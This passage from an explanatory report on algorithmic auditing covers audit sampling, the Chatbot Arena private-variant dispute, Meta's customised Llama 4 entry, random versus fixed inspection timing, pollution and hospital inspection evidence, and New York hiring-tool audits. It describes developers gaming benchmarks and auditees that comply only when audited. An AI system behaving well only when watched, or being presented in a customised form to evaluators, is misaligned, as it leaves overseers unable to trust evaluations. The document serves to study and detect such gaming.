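The rule also fails honest auditees who have few cases. A small platform that receives 300 complaints in six months would fail every audit, however well it handled them. Burnat and Davidson suggest that future policies should consider how the sample size changes over time as well as how large it is. A sample that has always been about 300 is less suspicious than one that falls from 1,000 to 100 just as results get worse. An oversight body could also let small platforms combine cases from two or three periods.

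Escalation concentrates audits where there is already some evidence of a problem. Compared with audits every third round, it halves the total for unaudited rounds under the constant bias, from 400 to 200, even though it starts later. Against the shrinking sample, the first audit finds a gap of 0.05 and triggers seven more audits. Each finds the same gap, which is within the tolerance for 100 cases, so the auditor never formally detects a violation.

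Escalation does even worse when the auditee is honest only on audited rounds. The planned audits find no gap, so the auditor never adds more. This leaves ten rounds unaudited instead of eight, and the total rises to 500.

The benchmark judges each round separately, but an auditor could also pool the rounds. Eight reports with 100 cases each contain 800 cases altogether. If the average reported score is 0.35, the tolerance for that average is:

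1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/800) = 0.033

A bias of 0.05 would exceed the pooled tolerance, even though it passes each of the eight audits. Pooling also helps detect small biases in large samples. A bias of 0.02 is within the tolerance of 0.031 for a report of 1,000 cases, but exceeds the tolerance of about 0.016 for four such reports together. The calculation requires different cases in each report, and the auditor should decide which rounds to pool before seeing the results. Pooling doesn't help against an auditee who is honest on every audited round, because there is no gap to add up.

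The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses in an audit policy, but it can't predict how companies will behave. Its data are synthetic, and the auditor learns the true score exactly, whereas a real auditor's measurements would contain errors. Burnat and Davidson chose a bias of 0.05 and a tenfold drop in sample size to bring out the weakness of the tolerance rule. The simulation has no payoffs, so it can't show which method would be worth the risk to an auditee. Detection also has no consequences for the auditee. Burnat and Davidson don't estimate how common any of these practices is.

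### Testing 27 variants and releasing one

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models, and it provides a real example of choosing the best of several results. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site calculates each model's score from the votes. The leaderboard is commercial and has no legal force, but developers return to it repeatedly, and a high position is valuable publicity.

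Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see how each variant did and withdraw the weaker ones without the public learning their scores. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

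Both sides of the dispute that followed had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena's paid evaluation service has since reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

To show that luck alone can help a developer, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

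How much a developer gains is harder to estimate. As with the five estimates, the expected gain depends on the number of variants and the spread of their scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported inconsistent figures, about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points for ten in a summary. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

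Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Suppose a developer tests ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the error in measuring each one has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) = 22.4. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 34 points. Luck accounts for 10²/(20² + 10²), or a fifth, of that gain, which is about 7 points. New votes would remove those 7 points, but the other 27 would remain because users of the site do prefer that model.

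Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead find the model that best suits Arena's site. They trained models on varying amounts of data from the site. With the largest amount, the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that software, not people, judges the answers on ArenaHard. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train for this kind of question, but not how much the leaderboard score would rise.

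Meta's case involved more than choosing a lucky result, and was closer to showing an auditor the wrong system. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters and differed from the one Meta released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted to the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's benchmark results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

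The site's rules, which Arena says it published in March 2024, allowed developers to test many variants. In its first response to the paper, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought this missed the paper's point. The rule prevents a developer from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the developer can still release whichever model scored highest.

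Arena has changed its rules since then. In May 2025, LMArena (2025), as the operator was then called, introduced a "provisional" label for developers who had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The operator also promised a public list of retired models.

By April 2026, the label applied to any model with votes from before its release, however many variants the developer had tested. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that offers early access through the site must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

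The new votes remove most of the inflation caused by luck, and the written confirmation addresses the problem of customised versions. But Arena's more recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Readers who don't know how many variants were tested can't tell how much selection contributed to a preliminary score.

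### How many hidden attempts a result can withstand

Even without that number, readers can work out how many attempts would make a result unconvincing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. In one version, the top model led the model it was compared with by 2.61 standard errors. If the developer had made one attempt and had no real advantage, a lead that large would occur about 0.45% of the time. With 11 attempts, the chance is at most 11 × 0.45%, or about 5%, the usual limit for statistical significance. With 27 attempts, it could be as high as 12%.

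This calculation is cautious, because variants of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chances for one to score well by luck. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. In the simplest version of their method, the lead withstands 13 to 17 hidden variants instead of 11. Outsiders don't know how similar the variants are, so Yang and Chen give the answer as a curve rather than a single number.

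In most cases, though, hidden attempts made no difference to the verdict. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between models in neighbouring positions, and only three were statistically significant even assuming a single attempt.

The top score in a ranking tends to be too high even if every developer submits only one model, because the winner has usually been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this effect by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

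Oversight bodies face the same problem if they compare many vendors and reward the one with the best audit result. They could test the leading vendors again on new data before announcing a winner.

Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to state how many candidates they tested and to provide a record showing that they finalised the list before seeing any results. An oversight body could adapt this for periodic reviews by requiring auditees to register each trial audit before running it. The declared number is hard to verify, since a company can run unregistered trials on its own computers. Testing the chosen system on data the auditee has never seen is more reliable, because luck in earlier trials can't inflate the new result.

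## Choosing when to review

Keeping audit dates secret helped the auditor in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, and it is one of several choices about timing. An oversight body can review on fixed or random dates, after events such as a new model version or a complaint, or continuously. Inspection theory gives a way to compare these options.

### What deterrence requires

An auditee that cares only about money will comply if:

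chance of inspection × penalty ≥ gain from non-compliance

Suppose again that meeting a standard costs a developer $20,000 a month, and that the oversight body can afford about one inspection a year. If it inspects each month with a probability of 1/12, a penalty of $240,000 is just enough, since $240,000/12 = $20,000. If it always inspects in January, a penalty of $20,000 is enough in January, but no penalty is enough in the other 11 months, when the chance of inspection is zero.

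The oversight body has to decide at random each month whether to inspect, regardless of when it last visited. If it promised exactly one visit a year and came in March, the developer could stop complying for the rest of the year. With a one-in-twelve chance of inspection each month, there is a 35% chance of no inspection in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more, so the body needs a flexible budget.

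A higher penalty can make up for fewer inspections. With a 1% chance of inspection each month, the penalty would have to be $2 million. But the law may not allow such a fine, and a small developer may be unable to pay it. Mistakes also become more serious. If 5% of inspections wrongly find a violation, an honest developer loses an average of $1,000 a month under either policy, but a single mistake costs it $2 million instead of $240,000.

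The example assumes that an inspector sees only the current month. If the developer has to keep records that it can't rewrite, an inspector who comes every January can examine the whole year, and knowing the date helps the developer much less. Surprise inspections are most useful when the evidence of a violation disappears quickly.

### Inspecting for incentives or for information

Some oversight bodies can't impose large fines but can publish what they find. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a firm that cares about its reputation and pays no fines. Its product's quality is either high or low. From time to time an event resets the quality, and the chance that the new quality is high depends on the firm's effort at the time. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone. The regulator, which wants the firm to make full effort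 at all times, announces an inspection policy and sticks to it.

Let λ be the average number of redraws a year, r the rate at which the firm discounts future money, and k the cost of a unit of effort as a share of what a perfect reputation earns. If the next inspection is at time T, the firm makes full effort at time t only if:

expected value of e^(−(r + λ)(T − t)) ≥ k(r + λ)/λ

The left-hand side is smaller when the inspection is further away, because later rewards are worth less and another event may redraw the quality first. If q denotes the right-hand side, the longest interval between fixed dates that keeps the firm working is ln(1/q)/(r + λ). With random dates, the lowest rate that does so is (r + λ) × q/(1 − q) inspections a year. The table uses r = 0.1 and k = 0.5.

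| How often events redraw the quality | Inspections needed per year, fixed dates | Inspections needed per year, random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year on average | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Once a month on average | 17.7 | 12.3 |

A regulator needs about 30% fewer inspections to keep a firm motivated when the dates are random rather than fixed. With fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection, so inspections must be frequent enough to motivate it even then. Its motivation just before the next inspection is then stronger than necessary. With random dates and a constant chance of inspection, the firm has the same motivation every day, so the regulator can inspect less often.

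Fixed dates are better when the regulator mainly wants information, for instance to help parents choose a school. Just after an inspection the regulator knows the quality, so a random visit a week later would probably teach it nothing. It learns more by waiting until its knowledge is out of date. Varas and colleagues give aircraft checks, which US rules require at set intervals, as an example of inspection for information, and restaurant hygiene checks as one of inspection for incentives.

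A regulator that wants both should combine them. Each firm gets a quiet period after an inspection, and when it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others into a pool for random inspection. In one of the paper's examples, with r, λ and k as in the first row of the table, the quiet period is 0.16 years, or about two months. The formulas imply that the regulator inspects about 24% of firms when the period ends and the rest at an average rate of 1.3 times a year.

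A software vendor that retrains its hiring tool every month is closer to the second row, where both policies need more than nine times as many inspections as in the first. A good result soon goes out of date, so it adds little to the vendor's reputation. The quiet period is also riskier, because the vendor knows that nobody will inspect the tool then. In the paper, as quality becomes very short-lived and inspections become correspondingly cheap, the quiet period disappears and purely random inspection is best.

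Even the second row may be too optimistic about software. The firm in the paper can only improve its chances at the next redraw, whereas a vendor can change a cutoff immediately and reverse the change after the review. But a vendor can't quickly replace its training data or build a working complaints procedure. A fixed review suits these slower parts of the system, and random checks suit cutoffs, filters and the choice of model version.

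### When the inspector might not turn up

That analysis assumes the regulator always keeps its promise to inspect. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops this assumption. The auditee knows whether it is complying and reports this to an inspector, who can impose limited fines but must pay for each inspection. The paper looks for the cheapest arrangement in which the auditee makes full effort and reports truthfully. Since every report is true under that arrangement, an inspection only confirms what the inspector already knows, so the inspector is tempted to skip it.

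Fixed dates give the inspector a reason to inspect on schedule. If it misses one, the auditee notices, concludes that nobody is watching and stops complying, which leaves the inspector worse off than inspecting would have. With random dates, the auditee can't tell an inspector who never comes from one whose date hasn't come up. Fixed cycles are best in this setting because the inspector can't make a binding promise to inspect. Self-reporting alone doesn't favour them, and Achim and Knoepfle prove that an inspector who could commit to random inspections would spend less.

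The fine for self-reporting a failure rises as the inspection approaches. Otherwise, an auditee that discovers a failure early in the cycle might say nothing and hope to fix it before the inspection. After reporting, the auditee pays a continuing fine until it complies again, and the inspector doesn't visit in the meantime.

Without inspections, self-reporting can become a formality. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed them on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration.

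Fixed review cycles are a poor fit for software that can change overnight. As compliance becomes less persistent, the cost of enforcing it with fixed dates grows without limit, because an auditee that is breaking the rules will probably be compliant again by the next inspection unless it is imminent. The cost of random inspection falls. This differs from the table above because a fine is just as severe when quality is short-lived, whereas a published result soon loses its effect on reputation. For a system that changes every month, publicity alone is probably a weak sanction.

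It is therefore worth solving the commitment problem. Achim and Knoepfle describe two ways to do this:

- **Separate planning from inspection.** In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The body that chooses the dates doesn't pay for the visits, so it has no reason to skip them.
- **Inspect a fixed share of many auditees and publish the results.** Outsiders can then count the inspections. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021.

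Counting works less well for the largest AI developers because there are few of them. An oversight body could instead draw the year's dates in secret, publish a digest of the list and reveal the list in December. Anyone could then check that it had kept to its dates. It should add a long random number to the list before calculating the digest, because otherwise a developer could try every possible set of dates until one matched the digest.

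### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Achim and Knoepfle summarise related work in which the inspector can commit in advance to how it will time inspections. In that work, fixed inspections are best when the auditee's effort is meant to achieve a breakthrough, and random inspections are best when it is meant to avoid a breakdown.

When to review a project depends on how neglect affects how long it lasts. A researcher who doesn't work won't make the discovery, so the project will probably still be running when an inspection scheduled several months away arrives, and the prospect of that inspection still motivates the researcher. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before a distant inspection, so its managers will give that inspection little weight. They need to believe that one could come tomorrow.

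Random dates seem to suit most audits against social standards, because these audits concern maintenance, such as keeping a hiring tool's impact ratio above 0.8. The argument from breakdowns is weak for a hiring tool, however, because it can treat women unfairly for years without anybody noticing, whereas a bank's collapse is public and ends the business. The argument is stronger for failures that would force a developer to withdraw its product, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Fixed progress reviews make more sense if a developer has promised to invent a better safety method.

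### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep airborne particles below national limits. Many monitoring sites measure only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes the dates before the year begins. It uses a regular cycle because random dates would cost more to administer.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to compare monitored days with the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. At 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. The monitored day rotates through the days of the week, so weekly habits can't explain the difference.

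Three further comparisons support the view that people were responding to the schedule. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, or at sites that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. Across 490 sites that closed, Zou found that the gap disappeared after closure, mainly because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored.

The gap varied with a county's recent pollution. It was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. Local governments were also about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. A county that breaks the limit can lose federal money for roads. The warnings suggest that officials contributed to the gap, but they aren't enough to determine how much of it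 officials caused.

At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. More frequent measurement may therefore remove most of the problem, though Zou found a significant response at sites on this schedule that were far from any daily monitor.

These percentages don't predict how large the gap would be for software, because a factory loses output when it cuts emissions for a day, while a vendor loses almost nothing by switching models. The pattern is more likely to hold for software, since auditees close to a threshold gain most from a temporary improvement. An oversight body with few unannounced checks could use more of them on tools whose last impact ratio was 0.81 than on those at 0.95. It also needs an equivalent of the satellite, such as ordinary customer accounts through which it can query the tools on days when no audit is due.

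### Hospitals during an inspection

The Joint Commission, an accreditation body, makes unannounced inspections of US hospitals. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

| | Inspection weeks | Surrounding weeks | Adjusted difference |
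|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, all hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (95% interval −0.22 to −0.01) |
| Deaths within 30 days, major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (95% interval −0.74 to −0.03) |

Across the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, a difference of 0.12 percentage points is about 290 fewer deaths. The patients were similar in both periods, and the improvement ended when the inspectors left. But the confidence intervals come close to zero. Barnett and colleagues also found no significant change in infections or the other safety measures they examined, so it is unclear what the staff did differently.

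These visits were unannounced, but staff knew about them once the inspectors arrived. According to AcademyHealth, a US health research organisation, an inspection lasts a week and hospitals often train their staff in "survey readiness". It also reports that inspections come every 18 to 36 months, so a hospital that has just had one can expect a long break. The study can't show whether the possibility of a visit improves care all year, because it compares only the weeks around each visit.

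An auditor of a machine-learning system can avoid this problem more easily than a hospital inspector can, by asking on arrival for last month's decisions instead of watching this week's. It then doesn't matter if staff behave better during the visit, and because the visit is unannounced, the vendor has no time to alter the records.

In a Danish trial, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*) randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. They found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a modest effect. It is still evidence against assuming that surprise inspections always reveal more, especially when a hospital can't fix a problem between the announcement and the visit.

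Australia chose a compromise and now requires short-notice inspections for all its hospitals. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, a 2026 plan for a study of this policy, gives 48 hours as an example of short notice. That is too little time to retrain a hospital's nurses but more than enough to change a hiring tool's settings. The notice period should be shorter than the time an organization needs to alter whatever the auditor wants to examine.

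### What surprise costs

An inspector who arrives unannounced may find that the only engineer who understands the system is on holiday. The developer may have to interrupt a product launch, and a small company may have no staff to spare for the review. The oversight body also needs auditors who are available at short notice and a legal right to enter or query the system without negotiating first. If many people have to know the date in advance, one of them may leak it.

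Unannounced reviews are most burdensome when they involve interviews and documents, because these require the developer's help. Black-box queries are much less burdensome, since an auditor can send them through an ordinary account at any time. An oversight body could therefore review documents and interview staff on a schedule once a year, and test the live system on random dates. This resembles the mixture that Varas and colleagues recommend, except that the random checks should continue straight after the scheduled review, because the developer can change its software as soon as that review ends.

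### Reviews triggered by events

A fixed schedule sets review dates without regard to what happens to the system. If a vendor replaces its model in February, an audit from January no longer describes the product in use. An oversight body can require a review after a new version, a complaint or an incident.

It is difficult to decide how large a change must be for a new version to need an audit. Suppose the vendor has to order an audit when an update changes more than 5% of the tool's recommendations. It could release ten updates that each change 1%, which together could change up to 10% without triggering an audit. The rule should compare each new version with the last audited version rather than the previous one.

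A vendor that updates its tool every week can't have a full audit each time. It could run a short automated test on a fixed set of applications and call in the auditor only if the results change by more than a set amount. The vendor would soon learn to pass a test it runs itself, so the auditor should keep a separate set that the vendor doesn't see. There should also be a maximum time between audits, because the mix of applicants can change while the software stays the same.

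Inspectors in other fields already use complaints and news to decide when to inspect. Varas and colleagues note that customer complaints often trigger restaurant inspections, and that US workplace safety inspectors respond to reports of hazards. They also analyze a case in which bad news arrives without an inspection. They find that such news often leads to more frequent inspections, and that firms with better reputations need fewer inspections.

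Reviews prompted by complaints work only if the people harmed can recognise the harm. Diners can tell when they have food poisoning, but rejected job applicants rarely know how a hiring tool treated anyone else. Complaints about hiring tools will miss most unfair treatment, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. Competitors could also file complaints to burden a rival, so auditors can begin with a few queries and start a full review only if the results support the complaint.

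The oversight body often depends on the developer to report incidents, and a developer will be reluctant to report them if each report brings an expensive inspection. The body could adapt Achim and Knoepfle's rising fine by charging less for a prompt report than for a late one, and much more for a failure that the auditor discovers. The discount shouldn't be so large that failing and reporting it becomes cheaper than complying.

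### Continuous monitoring and its logs

Continuous monitoring removes the unobserved period, and it can cost less than expected. In EPA figures that Zou cites, measuring every day cost a site about $41,000 a year, and measuring every sixth day cost about $21,000. Six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much, presumably because a site has to buy and maintain its equipment either way.

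Software can record each additional decision with almost no extra effort, but interpreting the record is harder. The hiring tool with 2,000 applicants a year and an impact ratio of 0.83, for example, gets about 19 male and 19 female applicants in an average week. The 95% interval for a weekly ratio would run from about 0.3 to 2.3, so the auditor would do better to recalculate the ratio each week using data from the previous six or 12 months.

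Weekly tests would also produce more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%, so the auditor should treat a weekly alarm as a reason to collect more data before reaching a verdict.

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, distinguish continuous monitoring, which managers use to run their business, from continuous auditing, in which auditors assess risks and controls on an ongoing basis. Both require logs, which are automatic records of what a system did. For a hiring tool, the log could contain the following for each application:

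| Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Time and serial number | Whether any decisions are missing |
| Digest of the model, cutoff and filters | Whether the vendor changed the system around an audit |
| The application itself, in secure storage | Whether the registered model gives the same answer again |
| Score and recommendation | Selection rates over any period |
| Recruiter's final decision | Whether recruiters overrule the tool more often for one group |
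| Applicant's group, if stated, in a separate file | Impact ratios and error rates |

Perhaps few developers keep such records now. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for responsible machine learning. Of 5,733 uses of specialised tools, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% concerned fairness. Developers generally didn't log measures of fairness. Public projects may differ from commercial products, and only 22 people answered the study's survey. Still, before the year begins, an oversight body should specify what the system must log, because nobody can reconstruct decisions that the system didn't record.

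The log holds sensitive data about people who may never have got the job, so the rules should limit who can read it and set a deadline for the vendor to delete it. The vendor could also edit the log unnoticed, unless the auditor receives a digest of each day's entries. The auditor would still have to compare a sample of entries with the decisions that applicants received, to catch any that were false from the start.

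Whoever runs the monitor may also have a reason to make the auditee look good. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 working paper, reports that air pollution in Chinese cities dropped around the time the cities signed contracts with the firms assigned to run their monitoring stations. The drop could reflect a real improvement, or a firm could have been favoring a new customer. An oversight body that relies on an outside monitoring firm should know what else the firm sells to the auditee.

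A monitor can also be off when it would record bad results. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether US air pollution monitors tended to shut down when local governments expected bad air. They compared the shutdowns with the governments' own air quality alerts and found, among more than 1,300 monitors, clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

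An auditor can look for the same pattern by comparing gaps in a hiring tool's log with the dates of updates, complaints and poor results. Some gaps will be ordinary technical failures. The auditor can report worst-case bounds for the missing decisions, as with applicants whose sex is unknown. A vendor that keeps a complete log then gets a better guaranteed result than one that loses a month of records.

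## Judging published audits: New York hiring tools and European online platforms

People outside a company rarely see its logs or its auditor's working papers, so they must judge an audit from the published report. Two laws have produced the longest public record of such reports. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring tools since July 2023. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms published their first audits in November 2024.

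### What New York employers have to publish

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the New York law. Besides getting the yearly bias audit, a covered employer must tell applicants about its hiring tool ten business days before using it, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. DCWP (2023) explains in its answers to common questions that the employer must also publish a summary of its latest audit and the date it began using the tool.

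If the tool selects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median score of the whole sample. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 480/520, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 70/130, or 0.54. This is a flaw in the law, because an auditor who follows it exactly will report 0.92.

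Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same product, and one treats its score as decisive while the other gives it the same weight as the interview, only the first needs an audit.

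### Why a missing report proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as job seekers would. About five months after the law took effect, the students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that their tool falls outside the rules. But some may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private to reduce their legal risk. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the employers who visibly comply, but not those in breach.

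Employers have a financial reason not to publish. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Rejected applicants can't sue under this law when an employer fails to post an audit. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine, and a poor ratio on the employer's own website could help the people suing. No federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish.

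The published reports may therefore give too favourable a picture. Suppose 100 employers have had their tools audited, and 40 of them have at least one impact ratio below 0.8. If half of the employers with good results publish them, but only a tenth of those with poor results do, the public will see 30 good reports and four poor ones. About 88% of published reports will be good, compared with 60% of all audits. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Selective publication could explain some of that, but so could tools that treat most groups alike.

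### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but the researchers found audits for only about 2% of them.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier study, in which 96% of individual ratios were at least 0.8, because each report contained about 30 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have a 71% chance of including at least one that low. A single low ratio among 30 is weak evidence of discrimination, especially if the group is small. The 53% figure also shows that many employers do publish unflattering results.

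All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men and women overall. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% included a non-White group whose rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

Missing data make these figures hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it did not know this for most applicants. Using the worst-case bounds described earlier, Gerchick and colleagues found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. A reader's verdict therefore depends heavily on what is assumed about the unknown applicants, and neither figure estimates how many tools discriminate.

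Auditors didn't all calculate the ratio in the same way either. The law tells them to divide by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. This usually happened because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the highest rate. For example, suppose that a tool selects 40% of a very small group, 30% of Asian applicants and 25% of White applicants:

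| Group | Selection rate | Ratio if the small group counts | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 40% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Asian applicants | 30% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| White applicants | 25% | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Leaving out the small group raises both other groups' ratios above 0.8. This can be reasonable, because a very small group's rate may be mostly chance. The auditor should explain the choice, and readers who see a ratio above 1 should look for that explanation.

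About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. Besides the audit with randomly generated scores, Gerchick and colleagues found one in which every group had the same selection rate, a result real applicants would almost never produce. Using random scores is poor auditing, but it would be gaming only if someone chose them to hide the real results.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with such duplicates. This may be lawful, because New York allows pooled data. But the same figures in four reports are only one piece of evidence about the tool, and they may reveal very little about each employer.

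Comparing reports from different years was also difficult. Employers or auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. By early November, the researchers had found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though a few of the others may not have been due yet. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, which would meet the annual deadline without covering the past year.

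The reports often lacked basic facts. For 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the tool was first used, which the law requires, and for 62% they couldn't find the type of job. They also found claims that went far beyond the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

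Several of these problems would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each report to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in one public place. Every report would have the same format and include the tool's version number, and employers could no longer replace an old report unnoticed.

### How the city enforced its law

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

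The 17 violations are only potential ones, and the 32 companies may not be typical, so 17 out of 32 is not an estimate of the violation rate across the city. The comparison is more useful for judging the agency. A few borderline cases can't explain the gap between one and 17, so a clean result from the city's own review was weak evidence that a company complied.

Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the city received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period. Applicants rarely know enough to complain, and those who tried might not have reached the right office. Operators correctly directed only three of the 12 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.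 Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The city has since strengthened the agency but has not visibly changed what employers must publish. In August 2026, the agency's page on the law still linked to the original rule and recordings of 2023 briefings. It listed no new rule or public collection of audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change Local Law 144.

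Other proposals could help later. A bill from May 2026 would create an office inside DCWP to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. In October, the mayor proposed letting New Yorkers sue companies over unfair business practices (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*, 2026), but that proposal isn't specific to hiring tools.

The change in staffing may matter sooner. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year. The firm expects tougher enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that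 Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025, so even a few cases would change what employers risk by staying silent.

### How European platform audits work

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the yearly audits, also obliges the platform to give its auditor access to all relevant data. The auditor reports on each duty and gives an opinion overall, which can take three forms:

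- **Positive:** the platform complied.
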